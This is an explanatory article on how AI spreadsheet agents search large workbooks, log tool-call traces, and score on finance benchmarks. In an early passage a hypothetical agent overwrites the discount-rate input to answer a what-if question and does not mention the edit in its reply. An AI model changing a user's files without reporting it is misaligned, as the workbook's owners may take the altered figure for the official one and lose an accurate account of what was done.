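# How reliable AI agents are on enterprise spreadsheet work, and what their tool-call traces let a reviewer check

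## What is a spreadsheet agent, and what is there to audit in its answer?

A spreadsheet agent is an AI system that works on spreadsheet files in steps, either to answer a question about them or to build and edit them. It runs on a large language model, the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT. The model calls other software to read a cell or run a search, gets the result back and chooses its next step. Some agents log every step, and their developers offer the log as an audit trail. A reviewer can use the log to follow how the agent reached a figure, but still has to check whether the figure is right.

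### Workbooks, formulas and typed numbers

More than 750 million people use spreadsheets, according to Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a paper by Microsoft researchers. A workbook is one spreadsheet file, and it usually holds several sheets, each a grid of cells. A cell contains either something a person typed or a formula, which computes a value from other cells. Formulas can also point to cells on another sheet (a cross-sheet reference), and most financial workbooks depend on this. Here is a very small one, with a sheet called Inputs and a sheet called Valuation:

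| Cell | Label | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs!B1 | Cash flow next year, $ million | 10 |
| Inputs!B2 | Discount rate | 8% |
| Inputs!B3 | Long-run growth rate | 3% |
| Inputs!B4 | Growth rate last year | 5% |
| Valuation!B1 | Value of the business, $ million | `=Inputs!B1/(Inputs!B2-Inputs!B3)` |

The formula is a standard shortcut for valuing a business whose cash flow grows at a steady rate forever. It divides next year's cash flow by the gap between the discount rate (the yearly return an investor demands) and the growth rate. Here that is $10 million / (0.08 − 0.03), or $200 million.

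Suppose someone types 200 into Valuation!B1 instead. The sheet looks the same, but the 200 is a hardcoded value, which is a number typed into a cell where a formula should compute it. If the discount rate rose to 9%, the formula's result would drop to about $167 million, while the typed figure would stay at $200 million.

A formula can also refer to the wrong cell. If it points one row too low, to last year's growth rate, it calculates 10 / (0.08 − 0.05) and returns $333 million. Excel gives no error message because the formula is valid.

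This workbook is small enough for anyone to check by eye, but real ones are much bigger. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) based on financial modeling competitions and a training course. Its reference solutions, the workbooks the researchers treat as correct, have a median of about 2,600 cells, 933 function calls and four sheets.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

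A chatbot that answers in one pass receives the question, perhaps with some text from the workbook, and writes its reply. If that text leaves out the cell that matters, the chatbot cannot retrieve it. Gulati, Sen and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier spreadsheet systems for this limitation in *Beyond Rows to Reasoning*, because those systems select a fixed portion of the workbook before the model starts to write. Their own system, BRTR, lets the model search again when the first results are not enough.

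That repetition defines an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop of calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A tool call is one request from the model to a program, including arguments such as which cells to read or which words to search for. The model only writes the request, in a set format, and other software carries it out on the workbook and returns the result.

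Take the small workbook above and the question "What is the business worth at a 9% discount rate?" An agent might proceed like this:

1. It reads Valuation!B1 and gets back the formula and its current value, 200.
2. It reads the labels and numbers on the Inputs sheet.
3. It writes 9% into Inputs!B2 and gets back a confirmation.
4. It reads Valuation!B1 again and gets back 166.7.

Then it stops calling tools and replies that the business is worth about $167 million. The trace is the ordered record of those four calls and their results.

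The loop also lets an agent correct its own mistakes. In Uniyal and colleagues' test setup, the model writes code, receives the result of running it, and can revise the code and try again, for up to ten turns.

The software around the model is the harness (some papers say "scaffold"). It supplies the tools, the instructions and limits such as that ten-turn cap, and it can affect scores a good deal. When Uniyal and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 loosely worded tasks, it scored 18.7% on the stricter of their two measures when it worked through a Python library and 33.7% when it worked through VBA, Excel's built-in macro language. Yen and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. With the model held fixed, agents did substantially better on the AI companies' own harnesses than on the researchers' harness. The researchers could not inspect the commercial harnesses, so they could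 not identify the cause. Still, a score for "Claude" or "GPT" on spreadsheet work is a score for a model and a harness together.

Three products now put agents inside Excel. Claude for Excel is an add-in that is generally available on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*. ChatGPT for Excel began as a beta in March 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) dates its general release, on all plans, to May 5. The third is Microsoft's Copilot in Excel. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* lists one mode that edits the workbook directly, one that draws up a plan first, and one that keeps its responses in the chat. Microsoft used to market the editing feature as "Agent Mode". Copilot can run on either Claude or GPT models, so a finance team may use the same model in two products with different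 harnesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* that Microsoft also put those three applications inside the Copilot app in November 2026.

### What the reviewer receives

A reviewer can receive an agent's work as a written answer, a changed workbook or a trace. Each contains different information, and the reviewer may get only one of them.

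In the example, the written answer is "about $167 million", perhaps with an explanation. Claude for Excel adds citations that the user can click to jump to the cited cell. These help, but the reader still has to judge whether it was the right cell to use.

The agent's answer did not mention that it had overwritten the discount rate in the workbook to answer a what-if question. Inputs!B2 now contains 9%, so anyone who opens the file will find a valuation of $167 million and may take it for the official one. The products can make such edits visible. Claude highlights every cell it updates and adds explanatory comments, according to Anthropic. Copilot's edits appear under its name in Excel's Show Changes pane, alongside those of human colleagues, as Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) describes. Show Changes records edits to the file, but not what the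 agent searched for or read before making them.

A trace does list those things, so it is the natural place to look for provenance, the path from a figure in an answer back to the cells and steps that produced it. BRTR returns a trace with every answer, and Gulati and colleagues describe the result as "full auditability".

The trace is separate from the model's written reasoning. Many models write about their work as they go, with a plan at the start, remarks between tool calls, and an explanation at the end. The harness records the trace, which in BRTR's case contains each tool call paired with its result and none of the model's commentary. Suppose an agent builds the valuation formula itself, points it at Inputs!B4 by mistake, and then explains that it used the long-run growth rate. The explanation sounds plausible but is wrong, while the trace contains the formula as the agent entered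 it, including the reference to B4. Microsoft warns users that Copilot's explanations of its formulas can be inaccurate even when they are fluent and grammatical. The trace doesn't explain why the agent chose row 4, however.

A customer may also be unable to get a full trace. Anthropic states that activity in Claude for Excel does not appear in its Enterprise audit logs, although Enterprise customers can retrieve sessions through a separate compliance interface, which is still in public beta. OpenAI makes prompts and responses available through a similar interface, according to its *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*. Both interfaces are for administrators and compliance staff, so the person using the workbook mostly has to rely on the citations and the changed cells.

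### Four meanings of "reliable"

Calling an agent reliable could mean that its result is right, that its method is right, that someone can trace how it got a figure, or that it would produce the same result again. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

An agent can get the right result using the wrong method. In one task that Yen and colleagues set, the agent had to compute a twelve-month earnings figure at each quarter by adding up four quarters. It used a window that was one step off, but the quarterly numbers were so close to each other that it still got the expected value. Checking the final number against the reference solution would have missed the error, but the researchers' LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, caught it. The same thing would happen in the small workbook if last year's growth rate had also been 3%. The formula would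 point to the wrong row and still return $200 million until someone updated that row.

A workbook can also contain correct results without showing how they were calculated. In another task, a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the agent calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in as hardcoded values. The numbers were correct, but the judge failed the workbook and called the model "unauditable" because there were no formulas to inspect. Whether reviewers can check such results depends partly on what they have. If a trace had preserved the code that produced the numbers, a reviewer with the trace could have checked them, but a client with only the workbook could not.

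A figure can be fully traceable and still be wrong. In the earlier example, where the agent pointed its formula at Inputs!B4, the valuation of $333 million is $133 million too high, even though a complete trace links it to the cell responsible for the error. A reviewer can use the trace to find the error, but still has to look and know which growth rate belongs in the formula.

An agent can act differently on two runs of the same task in the same workbook because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. Uniyal and colleagues, for instance, ran the Claude models at a "temperature" of 1.0, a setting that leaves this randomness in. Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves on every one of k attempts.

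Two agents that both get 90% of tasks right on a single attempt can differ in how many they get right every time. If one always fails the same 10% of tasks and always solves the rest, it still solves 90% of them on all five of five attempts. If the other has a 10% chance of failing any task on each attempt, the share it solves all five times is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A firm could learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but a correct result from the second last month gives little assurance that it will get the same task right again.

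### Why finance and accounting are the test case

In finance, the workbook itself is often the product. Yen and colleagues describe how an analyst usually builds a model, managers and vice presidents review and edit it, and then the client's analysts and decision makers do the same. One of their tasks, from a 2015 modeling competition, is about the purchase of a fictional company, Macrohard. The agent has to build linked profit, balance-sheet and cash-flow statements and compute the yearly rate of return over ten years.

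In practice, nobody would accept that rate of return as it stands. A manager would want to change an assumption, such as one product growing at 2% instead of 5%, and see what happens to the result. This only works if the workbook has formulas that point to the right cells. The researchers argue that for this kind of use, a correct number matters less than a workbook that other people can read and change. That is perhaps a little strong, since a clear and flexible model with the wrong growth rate is still wrong, and in the toy workbook one reference moved the valuation by two thirds. But their argument does explain why finance people care about method and traceability as well as results.

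Finance is also convenient to study because it has modeling competitions and training courses with worked solutions, and professionals who already review each other's workbooks and can grade an agent's by the same standards.

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all leave customers to check their spreadsheet agents' work. Microsoft writes, "In finance, the answer alone isn't enough." Its own finance staff use Copilot in Excel for planning, accounting and tax work, but on its support page, it tells users to avoid relying on Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas, with finance as the first example. Anthropic does not recommend Claude for Excel for "audit-critical calculations without verification". OpenAI asks users to review formulas, calculations, citations and changed cells before they share or rely on the output.

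## How does an agent search a large workbook and record its steps?

The valuation workbook in the last section had two small sheets, so an agent could read all of it. In a workbook with hundreds of thousands of rows, the agent first has to find the right cells. BRTR, a system that Gulati and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published in March 2026, does this by searching. Its trace mostly lists what it searched for, what it found and what it then wrote. Gulati and colleagues base their claim of full auditability on this trace.

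### Why the model can't just read the whole workbook

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Large workbooks far exceed it. *From Rows to Reasoning* (Gulati, Sarguroh and colleagues, 2026) describes BRTR's predecessor, FRTR, and the benchmark FRTR-Bench, which the group used for both systems. The benchmark's 30 workbooks contain 3.9 million cells, and the longest has about 210,000 rows.

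Software that pastes a table into a prompt as plain text can lose information even when the table fits. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, explains that the grid disappears, so the model has to work out where a cell was from the commas and brackets around it. Models are bad at this kind of counting, and one asked a simple question about row 10, column 2 may answer with a different cell. Pasted values also leave out the formulas.

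Another option is to compress the workbook. SpreadsheetLLM, an earlier system, shortens each sheet until it fits, and with strong models it correctly answers about 90% of questions on a benchmark of single sheets. In Gulati and colleagues' tests on FRTR-Bench, where many questions involve several sheets or an embedded image, it never scored above 34%. They attribute the low scores to the compression discarding links between sheets. The comparison is a little unfair, because SpreadsheetLLM was designed for one sheet at a time.

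Cheng also compresses the spreadsheet, but lets the model retrieve more of it. In his example, a column of 909 formulas that multiply price by quantity becomes one entry with the range, the data type, the shared formula and a few values from the top and bottom. After reading this summary, the model lists the ranges it still needs and receives only those.

FRTR instead searches the workbook only once and gives the model the ten pieces that best match the question. One question in FRTR-Bench asks for the operating income of a company's EMEA region (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). The answer is in a consolidation-sheet cell whose formula adds up columns from two other sheets. A search for "EMEA operating income" could easily find that cell but miss those columns, and the model could not search again for them.

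Uniyal, Singh and Nadel (2026), in *Agentic Context Strategies for Multi-Format Document Understanding*, tested six models on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The models answered 6% of questions correctly with a single round of retrieval and 46% with retrieval plus tools.

### How BRTR cuts up a workbook

BRTR prepares the workbook before anyone asks a question. It cuts the contents into overlapping chunks, a method it takes from FRTR:

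- A row chunk contains one row together with the column headers.
- A column chunk contains one column together with the row numbers.
- A window chunk contains a rectangular block of neighboring cells.
- An image chunk contains a picture from the workbook, such as a chart or a scanned receipt.

Each chunk also keeps its sheet name and cell coordinates, which a reviewer later needs to trace a search result to its place in the file.

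Most cells are in several chunks. In the small valuation workbook, the 8% discount rate would be in a row chunk with its label, in a column chunk between 10 and 3%, and in a window chunk that might cover the whole Inputs sheet. The row chunk is the obvious match for a question about the discount rate. The column chunk is nearly useless here because the labels are in a different column.

Gulati, Sarguroh and colleagues found the same pattern at scale when they ran FRTR with images and one type of chunk at a time. It answered 52% of questions with rows, 58% with windows and only 18% with columns. With images and all three chunk types together, it answered 74%.

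### How it ranks the chunks

BRTR runs two searches for every query, one of which compares meanings. An embedding model turns the query and each chunk into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a query about "profit" can find a row labeled "net income". The model handles images in the same way, so a query can also find a chart.

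The other search, BM25, matches words and gives rare words more weight. It is better for exact figures and cell references, which have little meaning for an embedding model to pick up. In FRTR, 59% of answers were correct with the meaning search alone, 42% with the keyword search alone, and 74% with both.

Combining them takes some care because their scores are on different scales. A similarity score can't exceed 1, while a BM25 score has no fixed maximum. BRTR ignores the scores and uses only each chunk's position in the two lists, with a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

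score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank), over every list that includes the chunk

Here is how four chunks would compare:

| Chunk | Rank by meaning | Rank by keyword | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 | 0.03226 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 | 0.03202 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 1/80 + 1/80 | 0.02500 |
| D | 1 | not listed | 1/61 | 0.01639 |

Because of the 60 in the formula, chunk A narrowly beats chunk B, even though B came first in one of the lists. Without it, A would score 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and B would score 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, included the constant so that a single search couldn't push odd results to the top of the combined list. They tried values from 0 to 500 and found that 60 was close to the best, though the exact choice made little difference.

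The method strongly favors chunks that appear in both lists. Chunk C, ranked 20th in both, finishes well ahead of chunk D, which was first in one list and absent from the other. This is usually sensible, but it can rank the right row too low when only one search can find it, for instance by matching an account code.

A reviewer can also mistake these scores for confidence levels. FRTR prints a score beside each chunk that it passes to the model, but the score reflects only where the chunk ranked, not whether the figure in it answers the question. The example in the FRTR paper shows 0.0164 with the source "Vector", which is what chunk D would get. The highest possible score from two lists is 2/61, or about 0.033, so 0.0164 is not a sign of very low confidence.

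Gulati and colleagues compared how well five embedding models ranked chunks for 146 queries. They searched by meaning alone, and GPT-5 judged which chunks were relevant. The best model, NVIDIA's NeMo Retriever 1B, placed only 60% of the relevant chunks in the top ten, which is a good reason to let an agent search again.

### The search loop

BRTR first gives the model the ten chunks that best match the question. The model can then call five search tools. Four of them, `search_rows`, `search_columns`, `search_windows` and `search_images`, each search one type of chunk, and `search_all` searches all types. The model writes its query in ordinary language and gets the ten best matches. For rows and columns, it can also give a number, such as row 42, to restrict the search to that position.

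After each result, the model either searches again or answers. It might reword the query, switch from rows to images, or look up a row from an earlier result. BRTR stops it after 50 rounds of tool calls. The limit rarely matters for questions, since the strongest models averaged three to six calls.

Images take up a lot of the context window, so BRTR deletes old ones from the conversation whenever new ones arrive. It keeps their sheet names, coordinates and text descriptions, along with whatever the model wrote about them.

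The loop only helps if the model can use the search tools. LLaMA 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models in the tests, tried to write code instead, although it had no tool for running it.

### The planner and the executors

Answering a question may take only a few searches, but building or updating a workbook involves many different steps. For these jobs, BRTR adds a planner, a model call that splits the work into at most six sub-tasks and produces a dependency graph showing which sub-tasks depend on others.

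Suppose a user wants to add two subsidiaries' fourth-quarter sales to a group workbook and get a one-page summary. The planner might produce this:

| Sub-task | Type | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find subsidiary A's sales | Search | nothing |
| 2. Find subsidiary B's sales | Search | nothing |
| 3. Add both to the group workbook | Excel | 1 and 2 |
| 4. Write the summary | IO (other files) | 3 |

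BRTR can run sub-tasks 1 and 2 at the same time. It hands each sub-task to an executor, which runs the same kind of loop with its own tools and limit of 50. The planner's instructions require it to repeat every filter, such as a date range, in each sub-task's description.

Gulati and colleagues list six executors, for search, Excel, other files, the web, reading text in images, and validation. The validation executor checks accounting rules, such as whether a balance sheet balances. It would be very useful to a reviewer, but it is unclear how often it ran. The paper's condensed planner prompt lists only the search, Excel, file and web executors, and the usage statistics cover the same four.

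### Where the trace comes from

The paper sets out the whole process as Algorithm 1. In plain words, it works like this:

1. The planner searches the workbook for any terms that the task puts in quotation marks, to learn which columns contain them.
2. The model writes the dependency graph and chooses the type of output, such as a spreadsheet or a text.
3. The program creates an empty trace.
4. The program starts every sub-task that isn't waiting for another one.
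5. Each executor receives its tools, the description of its sub-task, the original task, and a summary of the results it depends on.
6. The model requests a tool call. The program runs it and adds the pair (call, result) to the trace. It also adds both to the executor's context, so the model can use the result in its next turn.
7. Step 6 repeats until the sub-task is finished or reaches the limit. The program then goes back to step 4 for any sub-tasks that have become ready.
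8. The model combines summaries of the executors' results into an answer, and the program returns the answer with the trace.

All the entries in the trace come from step 6. The program writes them, so the model can't leave out a call it made or alter a result it got. But the trace doesn't cover the other steps, including the planner's opening search and the final combining of results, which limits what a reviewer can prove with it.

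Gulati and colleagues describe a four-call trace from FRTR-Bench, for a question about a workbook with several sheets. The agent first searches the rows broadly, which helps it locate the column it needs. It then gets the values for each division and cross-checks them against a consolidation sheet before writing the answer. A reviewer could follow the same path with the workbook open, going to each sheet and cell in turn.

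Traces of larger jobs are much longer. The group also ran BRTR on FINCH, a benchmark of 172 finance and accounting workflows that draws on files from Enron and financial institutions. With Claude Opus 4.6, the median workflow took 37 calls. About two thirds of the calls came from the Excel executor, which reads and edits workbooks, and about a fifth came from the search executor, so someone reviewing these traces would mostly be checking reads and edits.

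### How much each part matters

Gulati and colleagues tested which parts of BRTR affect its performance by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 of the FINCH workflows.

| Version | Workflows correct | Median tool calls | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BRTR | 88% | 33 | 312,000 |
| No planner | 68% | 25 | 521,000 |
| Whole files in the prompt, no search | 52% | 16 | 583,000 |
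| No loop | 0% | 1 | 11,000 |

The 88% is lower than BRTR's 95% on all 172 workflows because the researchers deliberately included tasks the system had failed. With only 50 workflows, each one changes the score by two percentage points.

Without the planner, a single agent has all 43 tools and does the whole job in one conversation. It makes fewer calls but uses far more tokens, because every result stays in that conversation. The planner helped most when the agent had to find data across sheets or files, where accuracy was 86% with it and 43% without. Twelve workflows succeeded only with the planner, and two succeeded only without it. The researchers suspect that the planner sometimes splits up a job that one agent would handle better.

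The version with whole files in the prompt got 52% of the 50 workflows right, but some of its failures may have had little to do with how well the model reads. Seven workflows were too big for the context window, and three needed web searches and had no files to insert. If it failed all ten, it got 26 of the other 40 right, or 65%, which is still a weak result.

In the version that scored 0%, the model makes all its tool calls at once and never sees the results. It can't read a cell and then use the value, so it had almost no chance of completing a workflow. The score confirms that an agent needs to see the results of its calls, but it doesn't show how much a second or third search adds.

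### Agents that write code instead

Many spreadsheet agents write and run code instead of using search tools like BRTR's. Their trace is a series of scripts, each with the results or error messages it produced.

SheetBrain, an agent from Microsoft Research, first writes a summary of the sheet, then works on the data in Python, and finally checks its answer and tries again if the check fails (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025). The data stays in a Python variable, and the model receives only what its code prints.

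The SheetBrain paper shows why running code helps, using the question of which issuing country has the most transactions in a long list of payments. SheetBrain's code counted every row and found that the Netherlands had the most, with 29,622 to Italy's 28,329. An agent with ordinary tool calls read cells K2 to K1001, a small part of the column, and answered Sweden. On the paper's own benchmark of difficult spreadsheets, SheetBrain scored 79.1% with code and 65.1% when tool calls replaced the code.

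A reviewer has to check the two traces from that example in different ways. In the tool-call trace, the request includes the range K2:K1001, so a reviewer who knows the list is longer can spot the mistake without any programming. The code trace contains the script and the top three totals, but not the thousands of rows behind them. To check it, the reviewer has to read the Python or run it again.

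Code has an advantage when the answer needs arithmetic, because the script does the calculation and the trace includes the script. BRTR's search tools only return chunks, so if an agent with no other tools has to add up twelve monthly figures, the model does the sum itself and the trace contains no calculation.

A script can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the task was to total the fish landed in Scotland in 2023. One row listed 98,474 tonnes of mackerel, and the next row, beginning "of which", listed 70,475 tonnes already included in that figure. SheetBrain, running without its final check, added both, and nothing in the output looked like an error. The correct total was 163,802 tonnes, so counting the second row made the answer more than 40% too high.

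Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on a larger scale in *SheetCraft*. Their agent writes TypeScript programs to build spreadsheets and receives the error messages when a program fails. In 95.0% of 595 cases, all of its programs eventually ran, but only 63.1% of the finished spreadsheets passed an automated judge that compared them with a reference solution. In many cases, then, the trace would show a reviewer programs that ran successfully even though the spreadsheet was wrong.

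Both designs are in use. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, agents get a command line, a tool for viewing sheets and a tool for submitting the result, so their traces are mostly commands and output. Gulati and colleagues chose search tools for BRTR partly because agents that write code can get stuck in unproductive loops.

Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, combine the two. Their agent has tools for common spreadsheet actions, such as `find_cells`, `inspect_range` and `fill_formula`, and can write Python when none fits. They argue that smaller models make too many mistakes when they have to program basic actions from scratch, for example when deleting a row shifts the rows below it. The agent may read up to 20 things at once but must edit one at a time, which keeps the changes in a clear order. An accountant could probably follow a list of `fill_formula`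 calls more easily than a page of Python, though this helps only when the agent uses the tools instead of writing code.

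## How often do agents complete spreadsheet work correctly?

BRTR completed 95% of the FINCH workflows, but reviewers in another study passed only 38% of the FINCH workflows. On most other tests from 2026, the best headline scores range from 16% to 77%. The low scores come mostly from tests that require everything in a task to be right, and the high scores mostly from tests that give partial credit. Agents now score much higher on short tasks with small workbooks.

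### Short tasks from Excel forums

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) contains 912 questions that people posted on Excel forums. In one, a user wants to extract part of a text string from each cell in a column, with the answers in cells B3 to B14. The researchers run each solution on several versions of the workbook, so an agent can't pass with a solution that works on only one file.

The highest score that Ma and colleagues show for the full set is 70.48%, but agents do better on a 400-task version called Verified. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports that the company's Excel agent solved 370 of the 400 tasks, and describes 19 of the 30 failures as debatable and only 11 as wrong. The company has an interest in calling its own failures debatable, but even if all 30 were wrong, there would be little room for improvement on Verified.

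Few company workbooks are as simple as those in SpreadsheetBench. Yen and colleagues found that its median workbook has about 100 cells and ten function calls on a single sheet. The median reference solution in their own benchmark, MBABench, has 26 times as many cells and 93 times as many function calls.

Size matters because the chances of an error add up. Suppose an agent gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, and an error in one cell makes an error in the next no more likely. It would fill in the twelve cells from B3 to B14 without a mistake 98.8% of the time. With 1,164 cells to fill in, it would get them all right only 31% of the time:

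0.999^12 ≈ 0.988

0.999^1164 ≈ 0.312

### Most cells right, most workbooks wrong

*SpreadsheetBench 2*, the June 2026 successor to *SpreadsheetBench*, includes financial-modeling tasks that require changing an average of 1,164.5 cells. Across all 321 tasks, the averages are 593.5 changed cells and 11.8 sheets per workbook. Financial experts created the tasks by building complete workbooks and then removing parts or planting errors. Two other experts solved each task independently to check that it had only one right answer.

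The researchers grade most tasks in two ways. For the cell-level score, they find the cells that have to change and compute the share that end up with the right value. For the task-level score, they count a workbook only if every cell matches the reference solution, including the cells the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tested, scored as follows:

| Type of task | Tasks | Average cells to change | Cells right | Whole tasks right |
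|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 65.7 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modeling | 100 | 1,164.5 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 656.6 | 50.4% | 12.0% |

The other 24 tasks involve making charts, which an AI model grades from an image. Claude got 34.89% of all tasks right. Debugging was the hardest category for every model except one. The instructions for debugging tasks don't tell the agent where the errors are or what kind to look for.

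The financial-modeling scores look odd next to each other. If Claude had a 90% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the rest, it would almost never produce a perfect workbook:

0.9^1164 < 10^-53

Yet 34 of its 100 workbooks were perfect. The errors must therefore cluster, with many in some workbooks and none in others. If errors were independent, even a workbook with only 100 cells would be perfect about once in 38,000 attempts, so the smaller workbooks can't explain the result.

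The two scores also reveal how bad the failed workbooks were. The 34 perfect ones had 100% of their cells right, so to bring the average down to 89.69%, the other 66 must have averaged:

(89.69 − 34) / 0.66 ≈ 84.4%

About 16% of the cells in an average failed workbook were wrong, which would be roughly 180 cells in a workbook of average size.

Claude probably didn't make 180 separate mistakes in each of them, because formulas pass a mistake on to other cells. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, describe a model that tracks a company's finances daily for ten years. If the agent forgets to deduct a $100 expense on the first day, the cash balance is wrong on all 3,653 days, but a reviewer could fix them all by correcting one cell.

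The cell-level score is a poor guide to how much repair a workbook needs, because one mistake can make 180 cells wrong, and a workbook's only wrong cell may be the valuation the client asked for.

The task-level score can be too strict. Read literally, the rule fails a workbook if the agent adds a helpful note in an empty cell. But the score estimates how often a reviewer who checked the whole workbook would find nothing to fix. With a score of 34%, the reviewer would still have to check every workbook, because nothing shows which ones are perfect.

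The choice of score can change which model looks better. In financial modeling, Qwen3.5 got more cells right than Kimi K2.5 (69.6% versus 64.9%) but fewer workbooks (10 versus 15). With 100 tasks, a gap of five workbooks could easily be luck, and the researchers report no error bars because running the models is expensive. The top three models, at 34, 33 and 31 workbooks, are effectively tied.

### Newer models and other harnesses

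Claude Opus 4.6 still leads the official *SpreadsheetBench 2* leaderboard, but all its entries date from March 2026. AI companies have tested newer models themselves. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, put Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.1 percentage points, according to *Why Kimi K3’s Launch-Week Scores Need a Portability Audit*. That is about a third of one task on a 321-task benchmark. Moonshot ran both models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, so comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol reflect the harness as well as the model.

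The harness may have a large effect, particularly on the task-level score. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested one model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on 50 tasks. The cell-level scores were all within about four points of each other, but the task-level score was 15.45% in the benchmark's own harness, 14.20% in Claude Code, and 8.66% in two other coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code. The paper suggests that general coding harnesses can produce plausible edits without getting the whole workbook right. That may be so, but on 50 tasks the difference between the best and worst harness is only three or four tasks.

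The researchers also had people operate four spreadsheet products by hand on 30 difficult tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest of the four, at 15.4%, and none of them beat the leading models in the researchers' harness. This is some evidence that agents sold for use in Excel aren't necessarily better at spreadsheet work, though the products have changed since then.

When experts inspected workbooks for MBABench, Yen and colleagues similarly found that Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel produced lower-quality workbooks than the ordinary web version of Claude, with more inconsistent font colors and missing units. As a group, though, the AI companies' harnesses beat the researchers' own and separated the models more clearly. The leading models all scored about the same on the researchers' harness, so a ranking from one harness may not hold in another.

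### Right formulas, wrong numbers

The *Excel Modeling Benchmark* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, includes many newer AI models. Agents get a business scenario and source files and have to build the kind of financial model used in investment banking and private equity. Each task would take a human expert at least five hours.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1 of the benchmark with 76.67%, and the next three models were within 1.5 points. Fable 5.1 cost about $16 and took about half an hour per task. Newer models scored much higher than older ones from the same companies. Google's score rose from 52.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 75.2% with Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's rose from 63.7% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 75.9% with Claude Opus 5.5.

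These scores are not the share of workbooks that were right. Agents do each task in two ways, and the headline number is the average:

- In Template mode, the agent fills in an existing layout, and Vals AI compares the cells with a reference solution. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.8%.
- In Scratch mode, the agent designs the workbook itself and gets partial credit for each check it passes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%.

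Weaker models often do much worse in Template mode, where every value has to be in the expected cell. Grok 4.5 scored 38.3% there and 67.3% in Scratch mode.

The Scratch checks cover numbers, formulas and presentation. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks and 81% of the presentation checks, but only 64% of the number checks. Other leading models had a similar gap.

For example, suppose an agent working on the small valuation workbook from the first section writes the formula correctly but enters a discount rate of 9% when the source file gives 8%. The formula still points to the right cells, so it passes its check. But the valuation comes out at $167 million instead of $200 million, so the number check fails, as would any other number check that depends on the valuation.

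A reviewer who checks only whether formulas point to the right cells could therefore approve a workbook full of wrong numbers. The first section described the opposite case, in which an agent got the right number with the wrong method, so a reviewer needs to check both the formulas and the numbers.

The results by type of spreadsheet fit this explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where a mistake tends to stay in one place. It scored 70% on discounted cash flow models, which value a company from its expected future cash, and the same on leveraged buyout models, which calculate the return on a company bought largely with debt. Vals AI describes each as one long chain of linked calculations.

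Claude Haiku 5.5 passed at least 69% of each kind of check, yet its overall Scratch score was 53.5%. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the breakdown by kind of check probably leaves out attempts that produced no usable workbook. If so, the leader's 64% for numbers may also be slightly too high.

Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 1.1, which uses GPT-6 Luna as the LLM judge for the Scratch checks. A score on the new version could differ from these because the judge is stricter or more lenient, even if the agent's work is equally good.

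Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of financial research, compares scoring rules more directly because it grades the same answers with and without partial credit. Its questions are about company filings rather than workbooks, so the scores themselves matter less here. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 65.40% when partial credit counts. The best score without partial credit is 50.88% in one part of the results and 55.79% in another, so requiring a perfect answer lowers the top score by about ten to fifteen points.

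### Harder tasks and stricter standards

Yen and colleagues rated MBABench tasks by difficulty. Level 2 tasks generally don't require deep financial expertise, while recent graduates couldn't do level 4 tasks without help from an experienced modeler. Claude Code scored highest at level 2, with 92.4 out of 100, and Codex scored highest at level 4, with 72.6. Most agents spent longer on the harder tasks but still did worse on them.

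The score out of 100 combines accuracy, formula quality, and formatting, using weights the researchers chose. A score of 72.6 therefore doesn't mean 72.6% of the workbooks were correct. An agent could lose points for a wrong rate of return or for inconsistent borders, though not equally many. The benchmark also has few tasks at the hardest levels.

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a stricter version, MBABench-2.0 (Poeltl et al.). It has 101 tasks, and the longest would take a modeler with at least three years of experience an estimated 33 hours. Each agent receives house standards like those firms give their employees, then builds a workbook from the inputs.

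Of the more than 20 agents tested, the best passed 16% of the tasks, and many passed none. A workbook passes only if the agent answers every question about its results correctly and violates very few of the other criteria. Of the 129 criteria, 105 to 126 apply to any one task. They include aligning numbers to the right and letting one clearly labeled date control the whole timeline.

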